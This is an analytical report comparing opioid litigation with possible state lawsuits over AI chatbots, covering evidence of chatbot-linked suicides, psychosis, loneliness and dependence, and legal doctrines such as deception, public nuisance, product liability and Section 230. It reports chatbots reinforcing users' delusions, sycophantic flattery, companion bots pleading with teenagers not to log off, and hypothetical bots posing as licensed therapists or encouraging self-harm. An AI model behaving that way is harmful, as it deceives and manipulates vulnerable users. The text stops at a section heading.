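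In 2000, states without triplicate forms received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the five states with them. Before the drug's launch, overdose death rates were higher in the five triplicate states, but trends in the two groups were similar. Afterwards, deaths rose much faster in the states without the forms. Alpert and colleagues estimated that if those states had been using triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived, their overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 would have been 34% lower on average, and their opioid deaths 45% lower.

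The researchers also tested other explanations. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms mostly did not cover, were nearly identical in the two groups, so doctors in the five states were not simply more cautious about painkillers. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their forms two years before the launch, and deaths there rose much as they did in states that had never had the forms. The main weakness is that the researchers had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. They inferred the pattern from the company's plans and from payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, when states without the forms were still getting 44% to 71% more OxyContin marketing per person.

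Most of the states had sued before this study appeared, and some of its evidence came from their cases. West Virginia's 2001 suit against Purdue, for example, produced internal documents that the researchers used almost two decades later.

*Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* (Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) looked at opioid makers in general. It compared $39.7 million in payments to doctors, such as meals and speaking fees, with overdose deaths in each county a year later. The death rate was 18% higher when the number of payments per person was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a typical difference between counties. This is weaker evidence than the triplicate study because companies may have concentrated on places where doctors already prescribed a lot. The paper also counted deaths from synthetic opioids as prescription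 opioid deaths, so it probably included some deaths from illegal fentanyl.

### Deaths and delusions

The most serious allegations against chatbots come from lawsuits. The attorneys general connected chatbots to six deaths in their December 2025 letter. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites a November 2025 Associated Press report on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions. In such cases a family may have a full record of what the chatbot wrote in the days before a death, but the record cannot show whether the person would have died anyway. Lawsuits also cannot be used to calculate how often chatbots cause harm, because some families never find the conversations and lawyers tend to choose the strongest cases.

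The largest count of chatbot-related delusions in the United States seems to come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They read the notes that mentioned AI in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder. Chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700 of the full group.

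The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so people in the early stages of an illness may be especially vulnerable, although 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point.

The true number of cases could be much higher, because the study counted patients only if a clinician learned about their chatbot use and recorded it. All but four of the cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. That timing fits the theory that sycophancy contributes to delusions, but it could also reflect chatbots gaining users and clinicians becoming more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation.

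Case reports give more detail about individual patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the psychosis itself to drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and total insomnia, so the doctors had to look for a physical illness too.

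Reports like these make it plausible that a chatbot can worsen a delusion. But the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that they cannot establish that one did, because nobody can observe the same patient without the chatbot.

### What OpenAI's weekly figures count

The largest numbers come from OpenAI itself. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that in a given week:

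- 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

OpenAI did not say how many people this was. However, its chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, noted at the time. The multiplication is simple:

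- Suicidal planning or intent: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week
- Psychosis or mania: 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

Dawn and other news organisations reported similar totals (*Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, 2025). The totals are large enough to justify concern, but they do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Some of the 1.2 million people flagged may not be suicidal. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its system misses fewer real cases, and when the condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the people flagged. If the system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the total. The system also misses some real cases, so the true figure could be higher than 1.2 million.

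Many of the others were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT. In federal surveys, about 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. These surveys cover Americans over a year and aren't directly comparable with a week of ChatGPT use worldwide, but any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line would also count the same in OpenAI's figure as someone whom it encouraged to die.

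To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare the number of suicide attempts among ChatGPT users with the number among similar people who did not use it, or who used a version that responded differently. Comparing users with everyone else would not work if people in distress are more likely to use a chatbot. Random assignment would solve that problem, but the trial would have to be very large. Suppose 1 in 200 people would attempt suicide in a year without the chatbot, and the chatbot raises the risk by a fifth. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a trial would need almost 90,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

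OpenAI is better placed than any university to make such comparisons, because it could look at users who received a new model at different times. But it would see only what people typed, and would often not know whether someone had attempted suicide.

The rate of 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues measures something different from OpenAI's estimates for psychosis, although they wrote that the two converge. Their rate covers more than three years and counts hospital patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to worsen, while OpenAI's estimates count anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis in a given week, whatever the cause.

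The tests of ChatGPT's answers in the same post may be more useful to a state than the user figures. OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations through two versions of GPT-5. The older version behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the updated one 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the older model did not fail this often in ordinary use. But the improvement suggests that bad answers depended heavily on how OpenAI had trained the model, not only on the user's illness.

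OpenAI also estimated that the update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. Without either rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many vulnerable people received a bad answer, which would be much closer to a measure of harm than 1.2 million. Even that number would depend on judgement, since the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

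### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from the problems its users already had. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative one so far on ordinary use, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services and checked for cheating.

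The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. A change of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The people who stopped also spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. However, the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or on broader psychological well-being.

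The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, which may have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The study also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most dependent users.

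More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If this explains the result, ChatGPT makes people a little lonelier because it is useful, which is very different from manipulating them. A state would have trouble building a case on that, and it is hard to see what a court could order OpenAI to change.

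Trials of more companion-like chatbots have found little effect on average. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, the relationship-seeking version temporarily lifted people's mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. However, participants who had emotional conversations with the AI ended up with relatively worse emotional well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships.

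These averages do not rule out serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot badly harmed 1 user in 1,000, a trial with 183 people would most likely include no such user, and a trial with 625 would have slightly less than a 50% chance of including at least one. A few weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop.

A widely cited 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI compared ways of using ChatGPT, such as by text and by voice, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that it had no group that went without a chatbot. The trial could show whether one way of using ChatGPT was worse than another, but not whether people would have been better off without it.

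Experiments on sycophancy are probably more relevant to a lawsuit than experiments on chatbots as a whole, because they test something a company can change. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises two of them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice can make people less inclined to act in ways that benefit others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer exposure can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. These effects are much milder than delusion or suicide, but the researchers could attribute them to a particular feature of the product.

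Evidence about dependence is mostly observational. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those who replied the second time had stopped using it, but people who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those still using it heavily had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But the second survey measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so some people may have turned to Character.AI because they had nobody to see.

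The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that some users have, or may develop, a pathological emotional dependence on chatbots. It cites OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of emotional attachment in their conversations in a given week, and other studies in which heavy users showed signs of dependence more often. With 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week, but signs of attachment in a conversation are weaker evidence of dependence than a diagnosis would be.

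### Evidence of benefit

Some chatbots seem to help people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, loneliness fell over a semester both for students with access to Flourish, a well-being app, and for those without it, but it fell faster for those with access. The app also seemed to support some positive feelings. According to *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, evaluations of two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, suggest that they can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and much of it comes from feasibility and observational studies.

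Results for a product designed as a mental health aid may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI, which people use for many purposes. The results still suggest that if chatbots refused to discuss distress, as civil libertarians fear, some people would lose a source of help, particularly where therapists are scarce.

### What surveys of teenagers can show

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates of how many rely on one for emotional support vary widely. The highest comes from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support.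 In another study, the figure was almost one in five (Gotkine, *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, 2026).

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. One 15-year-old told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was scared of failing a chemistry test. He would count as a stressed user, though perhaps not as someone seeking mental health support.

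In the JED survey, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, said the data could not show whether AI had contributed to this or whether students already in distress were more likely to turn to it. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggested both might be happening. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers over time to begin to separate the two.

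Surveys give states firmer evidence about who uses the products. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to a survey by Common Sense Media, an online safety group, although most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. A state can ask whether the companies enforce their age limits without proving that a chatbot harmed these children. Parents may not notice a problem in time to complain. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that most adolescents who seek mental health advice from a chatbot do not tell their parents.

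### Scale, severity and traceability

The opioid comparison is strongest on the number of people exposed. In October 2025, ChatGPT alone had more than twice as many weekly users as the United States has people, although most of those users live outside the country. Even a very small risk of serious harm could therefore affect many people.

On present evidence, the harm from chatbots is much less severe than the harm from opioids. Opioids killed nearly 80,000 Americans in 2023 alone. Even if chatbots have caused many times more deaths than has been publicly alleged, the total would be far smaller. Researchers have also found no effect on the average user nearly as serious as opioid addiction. This could change as people use chatbots for longer and in more parts of their lives, but it would be wrong to assume it will.

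How easily a state can trace harm to a company depends on whether it is looking at one person or the whole population. For one person, harm from a chatbot can be easier to trace than harm from a pill. OxyContin passed through a distributor, a pharmacy and a doctor, and many people who became addicted to it later died from heroin or fentanyl bought from a dealer. With a chatbot, the company usually has the whole conversation. If a state can get the logs, it can read what ChatGPT wrote to Stein-Erik Soelberg before he killed his mother. It still has to show that the conversation affected what he did, since he may already have been ill.

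Population-level evidence of harm is much better for opioids than for AI. ChatGPT became available in every state at once, so researchers have no equivalent of the five triplicate states. They could eventually compare users in Connecticut, which has new rules for AI companions, with users in states that have no such rules. But Connecticut is small, several other states have their own chatbot laws, and companies may make the same changes everywhere.

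The states can therefore expect to prove much more about how a chatbot behaved and what the company knew than about how many people the chatbot hurt. This seriously weakens only the claims that require proof of causation.

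## Which legal claims carry over from pills to chatbots

The claims that governments brought against opioid companies require different amounts of evidence about how many people a product hurt. A deception claim requires little and carries over to chatbots fairly easily. Public nuisance, the claim behind most of the money governments recovered from opioid companies, requires far more, and three state supreme courts have rejected it even for opioids.

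### Deception and unfairness

To win a deception case, a state generally has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and important enough to affect what the consumer did. The Federal Trade Commission developed this test, and Connecticut judges take guidance from the commission when they apply the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, according to the case notes the Connecticut General Assembly publishes with the act. Omissions are harder to punish because silence is deceptive only if the company had a duty to speak.

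Unlike a consumer, the state also does not have to prove a loss of money or property, because it is asking a judge to stop and penalise the practice, not to compensate anyone. Nor does it need proof of "public interest or public injury." The state's consumer protection commissioner formally asks the attorney general to bring the case.

Families are in a weaker position, since Connecticut appeals judges have ruled that emotional distress is not a loss of money or property. But in 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a claim by relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School against the maker of the rifle, ruling that the act covers personal injuries that result directly from wrongful advertising. A family whose child died after a company falsely advertised a chatbot as safe might be able to use that ruling, though it would still need to show some financial loss.

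Connecticut's test for unfairness is broader than the federal one. Judges consider whether a practice offends public policy, is immoral or unscrupulous, or substantially injures consumers. A practice can be unfair if it strongly meets just one of these criteria. The state's supreme court has declined to switch to the federal test, which always requires substantial injury. Tong could therefore argue that designing a companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely teenager not to log off is unscrupulous, even if he had little evidence of lasting harm. His February memorandum mentioned earlier cases over features that purposefully addict children, according to Privacy World.

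Opioid companies mostly settled the states' deception claims, so judges tested those claims less than they tested public nuisance claims. In a chatbot case, OpenAI could argue that "trustworthy and reliable" is puffery, a vague boast that no reasonable customer takes literally. That defence would not work for an age rating or a specific statement about safety testing.

A chatbot's own statements could also be deceptive. If a companion chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, the state could treat this as a misrepresentation by the company. The company might reply that no employee wrote or approved the sentence, but that defense would be weaker if it had already received complaints about similar statements.

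### How a penalty adds up in Connecticut

The $5,000 maximum applies only to wilful violations, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a* (2026), the latest supplement to the statute, leaves it unchanged. The standard for wilfulness is fairly low because it covers companies that should have known they were breaking the law.

Suppose a company runs 40 different advertisements in Connecticut claiming that tests show its chatbot is safe for teenagers, when its own tests had found that the chatbot often encouraged self-harm. Twenty thousand Connecticut teenagers see the advertisements and sign up.

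| What the judge counts | Violations | Total at $5,000 each | Total at $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim as a whole | 1 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Each advertisement | 40 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Each teenage user | 20,000 | $100 million | $30 million |

The first two totals would be negligible for a large AI company. If penalties were counted per user, the maximum would be about a third of what Connecticut expects to receive from the opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson.

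The $1,500 figure comes from *State v. Cardwell* (Berdon, 1998), a Connecticut Supreme Court case about a ticket seller. The seller had misdescribed seats to three customers, and the trial judge set separate penalties of $1,500, $1,500 and $2,000. The judge also fined him $1,000 for running an office for about six years without registering its trade name. The seller objected that the failure to register had harmed nobody. The supreme court upheld all four penalties because the statute does not require harm and leaves the amount to the trial judge.

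The case did not establish a rule for counting violations. The ticket seller's staff misled each customer individually, whereas an advertisement makes the same statement to everyone. A state might therefore have a better argument for counting violations by user if the chatbot itself misled each user in conversation.

Other states have counted violations in ways that produce very large penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A Connecticut judge could still find $100 million disproportionate to the offence.

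If the company then broke a court order to stop, the maximum penalty would rise to $25,000 per violation. A promise about safety testing is therefore worth more to the state as part of a court order.

### Public nuisance

In a public nuisance case, a government has to prove that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public, that this interference caused the harm, and that a court can order a remedy that would reduce the harm. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river. The remedy is abatement, which means the defendant stops the nuisance or pays to reduce it. Abatement suited the opioid cases because a county could ask for money to treat addiction without proving what had happened to each patient.

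Miller (2021) reported in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* that about 3,000 government lawsuits over opioids relied on public nuisance. Governments have lost most of the main appeals.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Oklahoma Supreme Court | Reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson |
| December 2024 | Ohio Supreme Court | Rejected the claims behind two counties' $650 million judgment against pharmacy chains |
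| October 2025 | Federal appeals court, applying West Virginia law | Revived a city and county's case against three distributors |
| March 2026 | Maryland Supreme Court | Ruled that licensed dispensing of opioids cannot be a public nuisance |
| April 2026 | Maryland Supreme Court | Threw out Baltimore's $152 million verdict against two distributors |

#### Why the courts disagreed

In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the trial judge had wrongly extended the state's nuisance statute to making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. The justices thought that selling a product rarely interferes with a public right. They also pointed out that manufacturers usually lose control of a product once they sell it, and worried that companies could remain liable for their products forever.

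The argument that a company can't control its product after selling it is much weaker for chatbots. Johnson & Johnson could not change a pill in someone's medicine cabinet, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it for everyone. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves would be closer to Johnson & Johnson's position.

The Ohio ruling depended on the state's product liability statute, which the court read as abolishing nuisance claims over the sale of products. Two justices disagreed in part and would have let the counties seek abatement. Justice Melody Stewart wrote that the "substantial size and scope" of an abatement award does not turn it into compensation, according to Fortune (2024). Ohio's statute defines a product as a tangible good, so an AI company that insists its chatbot is not a product may have trouble using this ruling.

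Governments did better in some trial courts. A New York jury found the drug maker Teva liable for a public nuisance in 2021, and a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against Walgreens in 2022. Judges in West Virginia let nuisance claims proceed, and by 2023 the parties had resolved more than 80 opioid suits there, mostly by settling.

The strongest recent ruling for governments also concerns West Virginia. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, Keenan (2025) wrote for a unanimous three-judge federal appeals panel that distributing too many opioids can create a public nuisance. The trial judge had ruled for the distributors, but the panel found that he had misread their duties under federal drug law. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders from one pharmacy that exceeded the company's own limit, but reported only 16 of them as suspicious.

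The city and county want $2.5 billion for a 15-year abatement plan. The trial judge had thought abatement could only restrict the distributors' conduct, and the panel rejected that view too. It sent the case back to the trial court without finding the distributors liable. The panel had to predict how West Virginia law would apply, because the state's supreme court had declined to answer the question.

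The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, criticised the ruling and argued that courts have mostly been sceptical of such claims. That description is fair for the state supreme courts, but less so for the trial courts.

Maryland's highest court ruled the opposite way five months later in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, with Booth (2026) writing for the majority. The majority reasoned that the harm from an opioid, unlike the harm from a blocked road or polluted air, depends on who takes it and how, according to Conduit Street's *Deep Dive* (2026), published by an association of Maryland's counties. Some justices thought the majority had gone too far. The following month the court applied the decision to Baltimore's case, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict*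 (2026).

Andre Davis, a former federal judge and former Baltimore city solicitor, told The Daily Record (2026) that the rulings had not ended public nuisance claims in Maryland. He expected a "very careful case-by-case analysis." *Maryland’s Highest Court Rejects Expansive Public Nuisance Theory in Landmark Decision* (2026) suggests that the decision may also affect claims against social media companies.

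These rulings give an AI company facing a nuisance claim today much less reason to settle than the opioid companies had. The distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to their $26 billion settlement in July 2021, before any state supreme court had rejected an opioid nuisance claim. Peter Weinberger, a lawyer for the local governments, said in 2024 that nuisance claims had produced nearly $60 billion in settlements and that the Ohio ruling undermined their legal basis.

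#### Whether dependence on a chatbot affects a public right

Chatbot dependence is probably harder to present as a public nuisance than opioid addiction. It develops in private conversations and, as far as anyone has shown, mostly affects users and people close to them. The right not to be manipulated by a product seems to belong to individual users, which is close to the Maryland majority's reasoning.

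Opioid addiction had obvious effects on whole communities. In the West Virginia county, 1,002 people died from opioid overdoses between 2001 and 2018, and the number of children in foster care doubled. Crime and infectious diseases also rose. States have no comparable evidence about chatbots.

Schools may come closest to showing a shared harm, because they could point to the cost of counselling students. In 2024 a federal judge in California let many school districts proceed with nuisance claims against social media companies. New Mexico has also brought a nuisance claim against Meta, and its outcome may show how far nuisance law extends to software. Even if a judge accepted that schools had been harmed, a state would still need evidence that chatbots had caused a substantial part of that harm.

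A nuisance claim might fit some other AI harms better. If an AI agent disabled a hospital network or a city's water system, the interference with a public right would be much easier to see.

Connecticut's cities face an additional obstacle. In 2001 the state's supreme court ruled that Bridgeport could not sue gun makers because its losses were too remote from their conduct. In 2019 a trial judge dismissed opioid suits by 37 Connecticut cities and towns for much the same reason. The attorney general has a stronger right to sue for the public, but he would still have to prove causation. The Unfair Trade Practices Act does not require that proof, so he has little reason to take on the burden.

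### Product liability and negligence

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item, or the warnings. Negligence requires proof that the company owed the person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury.

Neither claim achieved much in the early opioid lawsuits. Many patients who sued Purdue individually in the early 2000s lost, often because they could not show that the company had caused their addiction. Families have led the litigation over chatbots, and most of the rulings so far come from their cases. A ruling that a chatbot's design was defective also helps the states, because it makes it easier for an attorney general to argue that the design is unfair.

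#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and not to services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. A chatbot resembles both, because it is software whose output is mostly words.

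The best-known ruling on chatbots is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer protection law, among other claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The judge also kept Google and the founders of Character.AI in the case, Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project reported.

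Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas in its conversations, and treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not verify users' ages. That complaint is about design because it does not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

The ruling is less decisive than the headlines suggested because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The case settled before the court reached the merits, and Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open.

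California may produce the next important ruling. On 3 February 2026 a judge put several suits against OpenAI under joint management, as recorded in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding's name does not settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and says this description would be decisive if the court accepted it.

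Whether a chatbot is a product would be decisive only for product liability claims. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms are not products, but still let young users sue for negligence. In March 2026 a jury in the same litigation found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction. Her lawyers won without the court accepting that the platforms were products, although Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* credits them with turning social media harm into a product liability problem. A family suing OpenAI could also win without a ruling that the chatbot is a product, but it would have to prove carelessness.

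Congress could settle the issue. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

#### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI has contested both claims in Florida, where victims' families and others have sued it, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University or helped him plan. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable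 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument about foresight is stronger when a user asks ordinary factual questions than when a user describes a delusion for months. In the Soelberg case, the families have sued in both state and federal court, alleging that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed his beliefs about his mother. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The decision did not establish that OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

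### Section 230 when the company's model writes the words

Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider." If a Facebook user posts a lie, the person it harms can generally sue the user but not Meta. The protection does not cover content that the company created or developed, even in part.

The Section 230 defence is much weaker for chatbots than for social media, because no other user has written the answer when ChatGPT responds to a question. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI would fall outside the law's protection, although the case was about video recommendations and the court did not decide the point. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

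An AI company could still argue that its model rearranges material other people wrote, or that the user's prompts shaped the answer. The first argument goes too far, since it would also cover most human authors, who learned from other people's writing. The second might work if a user asked the chatbot to repeat a particular sentence. Section 230 may also matter more when a chatbot quotes a web page or when users write the descriptions of the characters they talk to, as they do on Character.AI.

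Recent social media rulings suggest that the states could get past Section 230 even if it applied. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok over features that keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Lawyers suing AI companies make a similar argument about chatbots designed to imitate people, remember earlier conversations and keep users engaged.

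Meta has asked a judge to throw out the March verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Even if Meta wins, OpenAI could not easily make the same argument, because its own model produces most of what ChatGPT users read.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment is probably a more serious defence, because it can protect a company's own speech. Character.AI argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's private injury claims, relying partly on its users' right to receive speech as well as to express themselves.

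Conway rejected this argument "at least for now," as the Associated Press put it. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm's output if no human intended to express anything through it. Garcia's lawyers summarised the ruling as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech, which is more than Conway held.

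There are reasonable arguments for and against treating ChatGPT's output as speech under the First Amendment. OpenAI makes many choices about how ChatGPT should respond, and a state ban on ChatGPT criticising the governor would clearly raise a First Amendment problem. But no employee chooses the sentence a particular user reads. Even if the output is speech, a company can be liable for some speech, such as fraud. In the Florida State litigation, a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

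This defence affects the states' claims unequally:

- **False advertising:** The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, so OpenAI would have little chance of using it to defend a false claim about safety testing.
- **Design:** A state that objects to missing age checks or poor parental controls can argue that it is regulating how a product works.
- **Sycophancy:** A state that wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users is closer to telling a company what its product may say. OpenAI could argue that excessive praise is a viewpoint, however annoying.

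Connecticut's new ban on using excessive praise to keep minors online may face this objection. The state could reply that the ban targets manipulation, and judges tend to give states more room to protect children. A sycophancy claim would probably be safest if it concerned the company's choice to train a model in a way it knew could endanger vulnerable users.

### Defences based on drug approval and doctors

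Opioid companies could point to decisions by regulators and doctors, a defense AI companies usually lack. The Food and Drug Administration had approved OxyContin and its label, and a doctor had to prescribe it. In 2019 a North Dakota judge dismissed the state's suit against Purdue, partly because the agency had approved the labels. Distributors could also say that the Drug Enforcement Administration had seen their systems for detecting suspicious orders and had not objected.

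No federal agency approves a chatbot before release, so an AI company cannot claim that a regulator accepted its warnings. But drug regulation also helped the governments suing over opioids. Federal rules required distributors to look for suspicious orders, and the West Virginia city and county could use violations of those rules as evidence of unreasonable conduct. A state suing over a chatbot, by contrast, often has to persuade a judge of what reasonable conduct would have been. Proving this will become easier in Connecticut in January 2027, when the state's rules for AI companions take effect.

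Doctors' role was especially important for causation. In the West Virginia case, the trial judge decided that overprescribing, pharmacists' decisions and illegal diversion of the drugs had broken the link between the distributors and the harm. The appeals panel threw out that conclusion because the judge's mistake about federal drug law had affected it. Purdue faced a related problem because it had misled the doctors whose judgement was supposed to protect patients.

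An AI company usually has no doctor to blame, so it will blame the user's own decisions instead. Courts have often treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, although there are exceptions. In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, which resembles Purdue's argument about people who abused OxyContin. This argument is less convincing when the user is a child and the company knew that children in distress were using the product.

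### What no appeals court has decided

By late 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether:

- a general-purpose chatbot is a product for the purposes of product liability
- Section 230 protects a company when its own model wrote the harmful words
- the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output
- dependence on a chatbot can be a public nuisance

Companies usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and a settlement can end the case before anyone appeals, as happened in *Garcia*. Meta's challenge to the March verdict may produce an earlier ruling on addictive design, but that ruling would concern posts and videos that other people made.

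Product liability and public nuisance are mostly matters of state law, so a chatbot could be a product in Florida and a service in California. Section 230 and the First Amendment are federal law, so the Supreme Court could decide for the whole country how they apply to chatbots. A state that sues over a specific false statement in a company's advertising can probably win even if all of these questions remain open.

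## The states' settlement with Meta as the nearest test

In February 2026, Attorney General William Tong spoke of AI and social media as one fight. Six months later, the states settled their claims against Meta, the largest part of the social media fight. They had used a multistate action, internal documents and a bellwether trial, much as governments had against the opioid companies, but this time the product was software they said was addictive. The case is the closest test so far of what the same approach could achieve against an AI company.

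### The lawsuits and New Mexico's win

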